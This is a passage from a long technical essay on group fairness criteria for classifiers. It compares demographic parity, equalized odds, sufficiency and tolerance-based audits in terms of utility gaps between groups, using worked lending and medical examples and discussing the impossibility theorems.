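Fadina and Schmidt credit ε-fairness to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), but the definition there is quite different. Kearns and colleagues take the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and require the product to be at most a constant γ. For false positives, the weight is instead the share of the population that is in the group and has outcome 0. They wanted to protect a very large number of overlapping subgroups. In one of their examples, a classifier selects exactly the black men and the white women, which gives equal selection rates by race and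 by sex but rejects every black woman. They weight by size because a sample contains too few members of a tiny subgroup to estimate its rate reliably.

Because the weighting multiplies a gap in approval rates by the group's share of applicants, a small minority can have much lower utility even when ε is small. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants but only 10% of a minority that makes up 5% of them. The weighted gap is only 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. If 80% of approved applicants repay in every group, minority applicants average 7.2 units of utility and the others about 37.5. This example is a better reason to distrust a small ε than Proposition 3, because it produces a large gap without changing the stakes.

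A distance that covers only the predictions can be zero even when the groups' utilities differ. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) defines approximate demographic parity as a distance of at most ε between the groups' distributions of predictions, and suggests total variation as one possible distance. Using total variation with ε = 0.05, selection rates of 60% and 56% meet this definition, but rates of 60% and 52% do not. The invented lender with equal selection rates has a distance of zero and a utility gap of 14.

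### Choosing and testing a tolerance

Fadina and Schmidt set a tolerance, τ, on utility itself and count a disadvantage as non-negligible only if it exceeds τ. They compare τ to a threshold in Blandin and Kash, but that threshold is the minimum benefit for one person's result to count as good, not a permitted gap between groups.

A total variation distance of at most τ ÷ (Umax − Umin) guarantees a utility gap no larger than τ. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, utilities range from 160,000 to 310,000, so a distance of 0.05 permits a gap of up to 7,500. An auditor who would accept a gap of only 1,500 needs a distance of at most 0.01 to guarantee it.

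Published tolerances rarely come from such a calculation. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. It uses a tolerance of ±5 percentage points for differences in error rates, chosen as the smallest difference that would matter in that work. This choice is reasonable, but similar error rates do not guarantee similar utility, because two groups can have the same error rate when one has more wrongful approvals and the other more wrongful rejections.

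A tolerance also changes the statistical test. With enough data, a test of exact equality, such as the chi-squared test that Gursoy and Kakadiaris use for joint independence, will flag even a trivial difference. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether a gap exceeds a preset limit. They offer one procedure for certifying violations and others for early warning. In large samples, the certification test has at most a 5% chance of a false accusation, even if the true gap is exactly at the limit. With the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive early-warning test has about a 12.6% chance of a false accusation at the limit, but it misses fewer real violations.

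Their method covers the average of any quantity within a group, so in principle it covers group utility. But it compares this average with a target that must be known, or estimated much more precisely than the average itself. The comparison group's utility could serve as the target only if that group's sample were far larger. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends the same family of tests to intervals with unequal limits. Such intervals suit a definition like Fadina and Schmidt's, which counts only gaps that disadvantage the protected group.

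The burden of proof matters as much as the limit. Tang and colleagues assume the gap is tolerable and look for evidence that it isn't, so a small sample will usually produce no violation. The Anterior evaluation finds no meaningful disparity only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies inside the band, which a small sample will rarely achieve. The Anterior approach is better for someone who wants assurance that groups fare about equally, because finding no violation may only mean there was too little data.

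Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, test the null hypothesis that the groups' treatment probabilities are similar, on average over all possible cut-offs, and that average utility in the whole population reaches a set minimum. Because the minimum applies to everyone combined, a decision rule can meet both requirements while one group gets most of the benefit.

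Fadina and Schmidt bound UD directly from confidence intervals in Proposition 9 by combining the highest plausible probabilities for the comparison group with the lowest for the protected group. This works if both weights in the reduced formula, U11 − U01 and U01 − U0, are zero or positive. In lending, U01 − U0 is usually negative because a default is worse than a rejection. The bound must then use the lowest plausible selection rate for the comparison group and the highest for the protected group. Suppose every estimate for the invented lender with equal selection rates could be off by 0.01. The gap in true positives could be as large as 0.12, and the gap in selection rates as low as −0.02. The disadvantage is then at most 140 × 0.12 + 40 × 0.02 = 17.6 units, compared with the estimate of 14.

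## What each common parity condition leaves unequal

Fadina and Schmidt warn that partial statistics, such as selection rates or success rates alone, do not guarantee equal utility. Splitting each group's average utility into averages over parts of the group shows how much inequality a parity condition allows. The condition makes some of these parts equal across groups, and any gap comes from the others.

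Let a be the selection rate, b the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Let g be the success rate among the selected and h the success rate among the rejected. A subscript gives the group, and a letter without one is a rate that both groups share.

### The gap under each condition

Under demographic parity, the lender approves the same share a of each group. An approved applicant averages g·U11 + (1 − g)·U01, and a rejected one averages h·U10 + (1 − h)·U00. Weighting these by a and 1 − a and subtracting one group's total from the other's gives

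UD = a·(g₀ − g₁)·(U11 − U01) + (1 − a)·(h₀ − h₁)·(U10 − U00).

Each difference in success rates counts in proportion to what success is worth to the people concerned. Suppose 60% of the comparison group and 40% of the protected group would repay a loan, and a lender approves half of each group. Approved repayers make up 45% of the comparison group and approved defaulters 5%. In the protected group, the shares are 30% and 20%. So 90% of approved applicants repay in the comparison group and 60% in the protected group. Among rejected applicants, 30% and 20% would have repaid. In the running table, success is worth 140 units to approved applicants and 0 to rejected ones, so the protected group's disadvantage is 0.5 × 0.3 × 140 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0 = 21 units.

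The differences in success rates have to account for the whole base-rate gap:

a·(g₀ − g₁) + (1 − a)·(h₀ − h₁) = b₀ − b₁.

In this case, 15 points of the 20-point difference in repayment rates fall among approved applicants, where they affect utility, and 5 fall among rejected applicants, where they don't. The invented lender with equal selection rates has the same base rates and also approves half of each group, but only 10 points fall among its approved applicants, so its utility gap is 14. If a lender approved repayers making up 40% of each group and defaulters making up 10%, all 20 points would fall among rejected applicants and the gap would be zero.

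Demographic parity also allows much larger gaps in utility. If a lender approved 50% of each group, but only repayers from the comparison group and only defaulters from the protected group, the comparison group would receive 50 units of utility and the protected group −20. Equal selection rates are therefore weak evidence of equal utility in lending.

Equalized odds is more restrictive. People who would repay have the same average utility in both groups, and so do people who would default. The groups differ only in how many of each they contain:

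UD = (b₀ − b₁) · {[t·U11 + (1 − t)·U10] − [f·U01 + (1 − f)·U00]}.

The expression in braces is the difference in average utility between people with outcome 1 and people with outcome 0. If a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, repayers average 80 units and defaulters average −8. The difference is 88 units, so the disadvantage is 0.2 × 88 = 17.6 units.

Equal opportunity relaxes equalized odds by requiring only equal true positive rates. It leaves the same gap plus the effect of any difference in false positive rates. Suppose the lender still approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but 40% of defaulters in the protected group instead of 20%. Another 12% of the protected group then receive loans on which they default, at a loss of 40 units each, and the gap grows by 4.8 units, to 22.4.

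As the comparison of bounds showed, the gap under sufficiency is the difference in selection rates times the difference in average utility between selected and rejected people. The selection rates are not a free choice. A group's base rate is the average of g and h weighted by a and 1 − a, so

a₀ − a₁ = (b₀ − b₁) ÷ (g − h).

If 80% of approved applicants in each group repay and 20% of rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender must approve two thirds of the comparison group and one third of the protected group. Approved applicants average 72 units of utility and rejected applicants get none, so the average is 48 units in the comparison group and 24 in the protected group, a disadvantage of 24.

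When every rejection has the same value, predictive parity leaves the same gap as sufficiency, because it makes the average for approved applicants equal across groups. But it puts no condition on rejected applicants, so the base rates no longer determine the selection rates. A lender could approve 60% of one group and 1% of the other, with 80% of the approved repaying in both, and the groups would average 43.2 and 0.72 units.

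### Which gap is smallest

The three lenders below face the same base rates and use the same utility table:

| | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates (S = 0, S = 1) | 50%, 50% | 56%, 44% | 67%, 33% |
| Approved repayers | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.53, 0.27 |
| Approved defaulters | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.13, 0.07 |
| Comparison group's utility | 43 | 44.8 | 48 |
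| Protected group's utility | 22 | 27.2 | 24 |
| Disadvantage | 21 | 17.6 | 24 |

An auditor who looked only at selection rates would rank these lenders differently. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) describes a commonly cited rule that no group's selection rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. The lender that satisfies equalized odds has the smallest gap and gives the protected group the most utility, but it fails this rule because 44 ÷ 56 is about 79%. The lender with equal selection rates passes, although it gives the protected group the least utility.

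The protected group can also be better off under a condition that leaves a larger gap. The sufficiency lender has a larger gap than the demographic parity lender, but its protected applicants are 2 units better off.

The ranking depends on the utilities. With the same three lenders, changing only the value of a default is enough to put each condition first in turn:

| Value of a default | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
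|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **15** | 16 | 26.7 |
| −40 | 21 | **17.6** | 24 |
| −120 | 33 | 20.8 | **18.7** |

The demographic parity lender makes far more bad loans in the protected group than in the comparison group, so its gap widens quickly as defaults become more harmful. The sufficiency lender makes more of its bad loans in the comparison group because it lends more there, so its gap narrows. When a default has a value of −400, the sufficiency lender's approved applicants are no better off on average than its rejected ones, and the gap is zero. If defaults are more harmful than that, the comparison group is at a disadvantage.

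The ranking also depends on how accurate the predictions are. With a perfect classifier, equalized odds and sufficiency both leave a gap of 20 units. Less accurate predictions move the two gaps in opposite directions. If the lender approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, equalized odds leaves a gap of 16.4 units. If 70% of approved applicants repay and 30% of rejected applicants would have repaid, sufficiency leaves a gap of 29 units. The gap under equalized odds shrinks only because both groups lose from the worse predictions and the comparison group loses more.

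Equalized odds makes the gap in selection rates smaller than the base-rate gap, while sufficiency makes it larger. Under equalized odds, the selection-rate gap is the base-rate gap times t − f, or 12 percentage points in the example. Under sufficiency, it is the base-rate gap divided by g − h, or 33 points. With very weak predictions, the gap under sufficiency becomes extreme. If 61% of approved applicants repay and 39% of rejected applicants would have repaid, sufficiency requires the lender to approve about 95% of the comparison group and 5% of the protected group, which leaves a utility gap of about 41 units.

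A result in Hertweck and Räz (2021), *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, extends this contrast beyond binary predictions. They measure violations of the conditions by mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. They write the violation of sufficiency and the violation of equalized odds each as a sum of three terms, two of which are the same. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

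violation of sufficiency − violation of equalized odds = I(S; Y) − I(S; Ŷ),

where I(S; Y) is what the outcome reveals about a person's group and I(S; Ŷ) is what the prediction reveals. Violations cannot be negative. So under equalized odds the prediction reveals at most as much about the group as the outcome does, and under sufficiency it reveals at least as much.

### Whose utility each condition makes equal

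Each parity condition is equivalent to equal average utility for some set of people and some kind of utility table. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* works out which. Its term for the feature that picks out the people to compare is a "claim differentiator", because the choice rests on a view about who has an equal moral claim to the benefit. With the outcome first in the index, the results are:

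| Condition | People compared across groups | Utilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | U11 = U01 and U10 = U00, with selection and rejection worth different amounts |
| Equal opportunity | People with outcome 1 | U11 ≠ U10 |
| Equalized odds | People with outcome 1, and separately people with outcome 0 | U11 ≠ U10 and U01 ≠ U00 |
| Predictive parity | Selected people | U11 ≠ U01 |
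| Sufficiency | Selected people, and separately rejected people | U11 ≠ U01 and U10 ≠ U00 |

The proofs all work the same way. For instance, among people who would repay, a group's average utility is U10 + (U11 − U10)·t, where t is the group's true positive rate. If both groups have the same U11 and the same U10, and U11 ≠ U10, their averages are equal exactly when their true positive rates are equal.

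The same step converts a parity violation into units of utility. Under the running table, if true positive rates differ by five percentage points between groups, average utility among repayers differs by 5 units. If success rates among approved applicants differ by five percentage points, their average utility differs by 7 units, because a repaid loan is worth 140 units more to the applicant than a default.

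Demographic parity is the only condition in the table that compares whole groups, but to guarantee equal group utility it needs the strongest assumption, that utility depends only on the decision. A cash grant that nobody has to repay comes close to meeting this assumption. The utility of a loan also depends on whether the borrower repays it, which is why the lender with equal selection rates could leave a gap of 21.

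The other conditions require almost nothing of the utility table, but they restrict whose utility is compared. For the lender that satisfies equalized odds, repayers average 80 units in both groups and defaulters average −8. Someone who thinks applicants earn a claim to a loan by repaying will find nothing unequal here, while someone who thinks all applicants have the same claim will object to the 17.6-unit gap between the groups' overall averages. They disagree only about whether a group's lower base rate justifies its lower utility.

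When base rates differ, equalized odds gives whole groups equal utility at every possible pair of error rates only if all four combinations of prediction and outcome have the same utility, in which case the decision doesn't matter to anyone. The same is true of sufficiency and the pair of success rates it equalizes.

According to *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, a bank that adopted equal opportunity for men and women would be assuming that approval benefits every repayer equally, that only repayers have a claim to benefit, so what happens to defaulters is irrelevant, and that equality is the aim even if it leaves both sexes worse off. The paper disputes all three assumptions. The one about defaulters seems the hardest to defend, since a loan can do the most harm to someone who cannot repay it.

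Predictive parity also compares only selected people, so the lender can leave most of a group out of the comparison by rejecting them. This is why the example with selection rates of 60% and 1% satisfies predictive parity.

Equal opportunity has a similar weakness when decisions affect outcomes. Blandin and Kash describe people with criminal convictions who will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If a classifier predicts that they will reoffend and the judge imprisons them, they do reoffend and count as unqualified. A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity partly by changing who is qualified. Blandin and Kash propose to count a person as qualified if some possible decision would be good for both that person and the decision maker. The people in their example qualify because leaving them free would have been good for everyone.

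### A treatment that some patients should refuse

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* uses a medical example to show what can happen under demographic parity when selection is worth different amounts to different people. A hospital has a new cancer drug that cures every patient who takes it but gives some serious side effects. The paper measures harm as years of healthy life lost over the following year, which is 0 for a cured patient without side effects, 0.4 for an untreated patient, and 0.8 for a patient with side effects.

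A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p loses an average of 0.8 × (1 − p) in utility from treatment, which is less than 0.4 when p is above 50%. The hospital treats exactly those patients, though it chose the threshold because of the treatments' cost. Clinical trials represented the minority group poorly, so its members suffer side effects more often and the hospital treats fewer of them.

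Equalizing the treatment rates would leave some patients worse off, though it might seem fair because a tendency to have side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a cure. The hospital could raise the minority's rate only by treating patients with p below 50%. A patient with p = 30% would lose 0.56 healthy years on average with the drug and 0.4 without it, so treatment would take away about two months of healthy life. If the hospital also treated fewer majority patients to bring the rates together, both groups would be worse off, because it would be withholding the drug from people who stood to gain from it.

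The example is invented, and it depends on the drug being a bad choice for every patient the hospital had not treated. If the hospital had treated only patients with p above 70%, additional minority patients with p between 50% and 70% would gain from treatment. Before raising a group's selection rate to meet demographic parity, a decision-maker would therefore need to check whether the next people in line would benefit. Baumann (2025), in the dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which constraints meant to promote fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

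### Two objections to demographic parity

Researchers criticised demographic parity well before they analysed it in terms of utility. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro call it "seriously flawed" for two reasons.

Demographic parity does not ensure fairness. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little or no training data for one group, so its predictions for that group are no better than guesses.

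Equal approval rates can leave a large utility gap even when the groups are equally creditworthy. Suppose half of each group would repay and the lender approves half of each. It chooses carefully in the comparison group, where 90% of approved applicants repay, and at random in the protected group, where 50% do. By the gap formula, the groups average 43 and 15 units, a gap of 28. Equalized odds rules this out because it requires the lender to approve repayers at the same rate in both groups, and here it approves 90% of them in the comparison group and 50% in the protected group.

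*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already raised related objections. An organization that knows little about a minority's culture may look for talent in the wrong places and select the wrong members, even at equal rates. A hostile organization could deliberately select unqualified members of the group, so that their failures would seem to justify later discrimination. Equal rates for a group also do not imply equal rates for its subsets.

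The other objection is that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out the perfectly accurate classifier, which gives loans to exactly the people who will repay. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes, and the group's error rate is at least as large as the difference. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates therefore add up to at least b₀ − b₁. For base rates of 60% and 40%, the sum is at least 20 percentage points.

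*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts physical strength. Requiring it to select men and women at equal rates could make it too inaccurate to be of any use.

For applicants, the cost depends on the selection rate that the lender settles on. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will repay and always approves repayers first:

| Policy | Comparison group | Protected group | Gap |
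|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all repayers and nobody else | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Approve 60% of each group | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| Approve 50% of each group | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Approve 40% of each group | 40 | 40 | 0 |

No version of demographic parity in this table helps the protected group. At approval rates of 50% and 60%, the group's extra loans all go to people who default. At 40%, the lender closes the gap only by turning away a third of the comparison group's repayers. This is a strong argument against imposing demographic parity on a very accurate lender whose bad loans hurt borrowers. The argument is weaker where predictions are poor or where selection benefits nearly everyone.

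### Räz's defence

In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) reviews the arguments in these two papers and finds the case against demographic parity "rather weak". He also argues that the condition has a distinctive role in judging fairness.

He answers in part that people can also manipulate the rival conditions, including sufficiency. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the lender holds a lottery that approves 90% of the comparison group and 10% of the protected group. In both groups, half of the approved applicants repay and half of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so sufficiency holds. But the comparison group averages 27 units and the protected group averages 3. The lottery violates demographic parity because the approval rates differ.

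Equalized odds constrains the error rates in each group but not which people the errors fall on. A lender that approves 80% of repayers in each group could still reject single mothers first. Swapping an approved repayer with a rejected one in the same group leaves every cell of the confusion table unchanged, so joint independence also allows this manipulation.

Räz is therefore right that the objection about subsets in *Fairness Through Awareness* applies to every group condition. His reply to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* is weaker, because equalized odds rules out careful selection in one group combined with random selection in the other. That pattern remains a good reason not to rely on demographic parity alone, because demographic parity permits it.

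*Fairness Through Awareness* proposed an alternative called individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. More exactly, the distance between two people's predictions must not exceed the distance between the people. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) proves that someone can manipulate this condition as well. Suppose an employer's scores satisfy it, and most members of a disfavoured group score between 60 and 70. The employer reverses the order of the scores in that range, so that 60 stays at 60, 65 becomes 55 and 70 becomes 50. The employer then lowers every score above 70 by 20 points. No two scores are further apart than before, so individual fairness still holds, but among the group's members in that range, the strongest candidates now rank below the weakest.

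Räz points out that group conditions would block some manipulations that individual fairness allows. For example, an employer could lower all scores by the same amount so that a group clustered just above the cut-off falls below it. Individual fairness would still hold, but the groups' selection rates might no longer match. This supports using demographic parity as one check among several.

Räz calls equalized odds and sufficiency "conservative" because a perfect classifier satisfies both. Demographic parity is non-conservative because it requires changing the status quo. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* presents it as a merit that equalized odds always allows perfect prediction. But perfect prediction still leaves the 20-unit gap. If the base rates differ because of past injustice, a condition that perfect prediction always satisfies cannot be used to identify that injustice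 as a problem.

One of the three terms in Hertweck and Räz's formula for sufficiency is I(S; Y), the dependence between group and outcome, which they call "legacy". It is a property of the population, so changing the classifier does not affect it.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* also claims that equalized odds is easier to achieve as a classifier becomes more accurate, which would align fairness with the usual aims of machine learning. A perfectly accurate classifier does satisfy equalized odds, but Hertweck and Räz note that smaller gains in accuracy need not bring a classifier closer to either equalized odds or sufficiency. Suppose the lender that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters improves to 90% and 10%, but only for the comparison group. Its overall accuracy rises, but it no longer satisfies equalized odds, and the utility gap grows from 17.6 to 25.2.

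If the lender has to restore equalized odds without better data on the protected group, it must again make worse decisions about the comparison group. Going back to 80% and 20% would return the gap to 17.6 without benefiting the protected group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes an advantage of this constraint: the group that the lender predicts worst limits how well it can do on every group, so it has a reason to collect better data about that group. The protected group gains only if the lender collects that data.

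Räz's defence best supports the claim that equal selection rates can express a legitimate demand, for example that a public benefit should reach every group, even where the records suggest that some groups make better use of it. It does not show that equal selection rates produce equal utility. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) observes that models trained for accuracy rarely satisfy demographic parity by chance, so employers and others who adopt it have to aim for it. Demographic parity is also used in practice under another name. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that a check called "demographic population representativity", as one published report applied it, is the same condition.

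## When a classifier can satisfy joint independence

Joint independence requires equal base rates, and a classifier cannot change base rates if the outcomes are fixed. When a lender rejects a good applicant, that person moves to a different cell of the confusion matrix but still counts as someone who would have repaid. Fadina and Schmidt write that base-rate parity "cannot be controlled" and will often fail.

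If base rates are equal, approving everyone satisfies joint independence, and so does a lottery. A more useful classifier needs true and false positive rates that are equal across groups, and *Classification* explains how to get them. Each cut-off on a score gives a group one pair of rates, and moving the cut-off traces out a curve. A lender that mixes its decisions with a lottery can also reach the pairs below the curve, so it can give two groups the same pair of rates if that pair lies below both curves.

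Suppose half of each group would repay. The lender can approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in the comparison group, but 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in the protected group. To equalize these rates, it decides by coin toss for a random quarter of comparison-group applicants. That group's rates become 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% and 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. Joint independence now holds, but the coin tosses have lowered the comparison group's utility from 43 units to 36, the same as the protected group's.

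### The smallest possible distance between groups

When base rates differ, they set a minimum for the total variation distance. This distance is also the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set of results. One such set contains the two results with outcome 1, and its probability is the base rate. Therefore

TV ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

Equalized odds attains this minimum. If the comparison group has the higher base rate, its cells exceed the protected group's by

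- t·(b₀ − b₁) for approved repayers,
- (1 − t)·(b₀ − b₁) for rejected repayers,
- −f·(b₀ − b₁) for approved defaulters,
- −(1 − f)·(b₀ − b₁) for rejected defaulters.

The positive differences add up to b₀ − b₁, which is the distance. For utility tables with a given range, the largest possible utility gap is the range times the distance, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has the smallest possible worst-case gap.

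Other classifiers can match it. A classifier reaches the minimum whenever the group with the higher base rate has at least as many approved repayers and rejected repayers, as shares of the group, and no more approved or rejected defaulters. For the three lenders with base rates of 60% and 40%, the distances are:

| | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
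| Largest gap under any table with a range of 140 | 28 | 28 | 46.7 |
| Gap under the running table | 21 | 17.6 | 24 |

Under sufficiency, the distance equals the gap in selection rates, which is larger than the base-rate gap unless prediction is perfect. In the worst utility table for that lender, approval is worth 140 units more than rejection to everyone.

Equalized odds does worst under an unusual utility table, one in which the lender's decisions affect nobody's utility. Minimizing the worst case is therefore reasonable when someone knows almost nothing about the utilities, but it is a poor substitute for calculating the gap when the table is known.

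The minimum also depends on distinguishing all four results. If every rejection has the same value, a lender can confine the whole base-rate difference to the rejected applicants. For example, it could approve repayers equal to 20% of each group and defaulters equal to 5%, which gives both groups 18 units. That would mean approving a third of the comparison group's repayers and half of the protected group's. Both groups would be worse off than under the equalized odds lender, which gives them 44.8 and 27.2 units.

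### The impossibility theorems

The best-known results about base rates came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. Both claims could be true, because the journalists were testing equalized odds and the company was defending a form of sufficiency.

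Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) establishes that a classifier cannot generally equalize the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the success rate among the selected when base rates differ. The reason is clearest in odds, the number of successes per failure:

odds of success among the selected = (t ÷ f) × odds of success in the group.

If a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each of two groups, the odds of repayment are four times as high among approved applicants as among all applicants in the same group. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6 in the first group and from 0.67 to 2.67 in the second. So 86% of approved applicants repay in the first group and 73% in the second, even though the error rates are equal, because the groups started with different base rates.

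As shown earlier, equalized odds and sufficiency together imply joint independence when every cell is above zero. Joint independence requires equal base rates, so if base rates differ and every cell is above zero, equalized odds and sufficiency cannot both hold.

*Classification* strengthens the result by assuming only that the false positive rate is above zero. This assumption is slightly too weak, because a classifier that is always wrong meets it and still satisfies both conditions, whatever the base rates are. Such a classifier approves every defaulter and no repayer, so nobody would use it, and the perfect classifier is the only exception of practical interest. A lender that approves 80% of repayers and no defaulters is nearly another exception. It satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, but the success rates among rejected applicants still differ between groups.

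Perfect prediction avoids the conflict between the conditions but still leaves a 20-unit gap in the running example. In general, everyone with outcome 1 gets U11 and everyone else gets U00, so

UD = (b₀ − b₁) · (U11 − U00).

The gap disappears only if a correct decision is worth the same to people with either outcome. The clinical example from Pfohl and colleagues has this property, because patients lose utility only when the model's estimate of their risk is wrong. Lending does not, since a repaid loan is worth more than a justified rejection.

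Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They required calibration within each group, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have outcome 1. They also required people with outcome 1 to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people with outcome 0. Call these averages m₁ and m₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

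b = b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀, or b·(1 − m₁) = (1 − b)·m₀.

If the groups have the same m₁ and m₀, only one value of b solves this equation, unless prediction is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). Suppose instead that the base rate is 60% in the comparison group and 40% in the protected group, and that repayers' scores average 0.8 in both. For the scores to be calibrated, defaulters' scores must average 0.30 in the comparison group and 0.13 in the protected group.

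Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even when small violations are allowed, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect. The smaller the permitted violations, the nearer to equal or perfect they must be.

Fadina and Schmidt assume that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of outcome 1, whatever their group. Any rule that uses only those features then satisfies joint independence among people who share them, even when joint independence is impossible across whole groups. Because they compare only people with the same features, their condition may be much easier to meet than the impossibility theorems suggest, but it guarantees nothing about whole groups.

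### Total fairness and the map of compatible conditions

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses a longer definition of total fairness, which requires demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, plus equal overall accuracy and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. The last two conditions also hold when each cell of the confusion matrix contains the same proportion of every group, so this definition is still equivalent to joint independence.

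They illustrated the conflict with invented parole data. Half of the women succeed on parole and a third of the men do, but the error rates are 40% for both sexes and both outcomes. An adjustment to the men's predictions then makes a prediction of success equally reliable for men and women:

| Share of each sex | Women | Men | Men after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed, predicted to succeed | 30% | 20% | 20% |
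| Fail, predicted to succeed | 20% | 27% | 13% |
| Succeed, predicted to fail | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Fail, predicted to fail | 30% | 40% | 53% |
| Predictions of success that come true | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| Total variation distance from women | | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Before the adjustment, the distance equals the base-rate gap, as it must under equalized odds. The adjustment achieves predictive parity but increases the distance from joint independence. It also lowers the share of men predicted to succeed from 47% to 33%.

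Berk and colleagues concluded that total fairness "cannot be achieved" in practice, because equal base rates and perfect prediction are "virtually never" available. They are right about exact equality, but the size of the base-rate gap matters more than whether it is zero. Base rates of 51% and 50% would fail their test, yet equalized odds would then limit the utility gap to 1% of the table's range.

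Defrance and De Bie (2023) asked which conditions can hold together when base rates differ. They considered seven: demographic parity, predictive parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal success rates among the rejected, and the two extra conditions from total fairness. They counted a combination as possible if it can hold across a range of unequal base rates and leaves the cells some freedom to vary. Every pair is possible, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. Twelve of the possible combinations, seven pairs and the five sets of three, cannot be extended with another condition.

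One of the five combines demographic parity with equal true and false positive rates (equalized odds). When base rates differ, only an uninformative classifier, such as a lottery, can satisfy both. Defrance and De Bie count this combination as possible because a lottery can approve any share of applicants, although they had meant to exclude combinations that make a classifier useless.

*Classification* notes that this restriction disappears with more than two outcomes. Suppose that in both groups a lender approves 20% of applicants who would default, 50% of those who would repay late and 80% of those who would repay on time. These outcomes make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the comparison group and 40%, 20% and 40% of the protected group. The lender approves half of each group, so both conditions hold and the predictions are informative. But if a loan repaid late is worth 30 units, average utility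 per applicant is 27.6 units in the comparison group and 31.8 in the protected group.

Of the combinations Defrance and De Bie map, the pair of demographic parity and predictive parity is the most useful for group utility. In the reduced setting, it is sufficient for equal group utility. They confirm algebraically that the pair does not restrict the base rates, so a lender can satisfy it even where joint independence is impossible.

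### What ordinary training produces

Most developers train a model to minimize its average error and impose no fairness condition. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) showed that such a model comes closest to satisfying sufficiency and calibration. They compared its average loss with that of the best possible score, which uses all the features and the person's group. If the loss is squared error and the difference is e, the average violation of each condition is at most 4√e.

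This bound helps explain why ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency, but it is a weak numerical guarantee because e must be below about 0.00016 to limit the violation to 0.05. Liu and colleagues proved that the square root cannot be improved in the worst case. In their experiments on census income data and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, however, ordinary models came fairly close to calibration for many different groups, including when the score did not use the group attribute.

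The same models move away from the other conditions. As the loss approaches its minimum, the violation of demographic parity cannot fall much below the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. In the 2019 conference version of the paper, Liu and colleagues show that the best possible score violates equalized odds by at least that average distance multiplied by the noise in the outcome, which is the variance that remains once the features and group are known. When prediction is perfect, the noise and this lower bound are both zero.

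Calibration does little to limit the decisions a lender makes from scores. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, give an example with four equally common types of people, whose chances of success are 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%. A calibrated score with a cut-off of 0.5 selects 25%, 50% or all of the people, depending on which types the model pools.

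A cut-off can turn a small base-rate gap into a large gap in decisions. Suppose every member of the comparison group has a 55% chance of repaying and every member of the protected group has a 45% chance. Scores equal to these probabilities are calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves the whole comparison group and nobody else. A base-rate gap of 0.10 becomes a total variation distance of 1 between the groups' decisions, and the groups average 37 and 0 units. Höltgen and Oliver found that leaving the protected attribute out of a model can reduce gaps in selection rates with almost no loss of accuracy, especially in logistic regression.

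### What equalized odds costs in accuracy

Mutual information splits the dependence between a person's group and their result into two parts:

I(S; (Y, Ŷ)) = I(S; Y) + I(S; Ŷ | Y).

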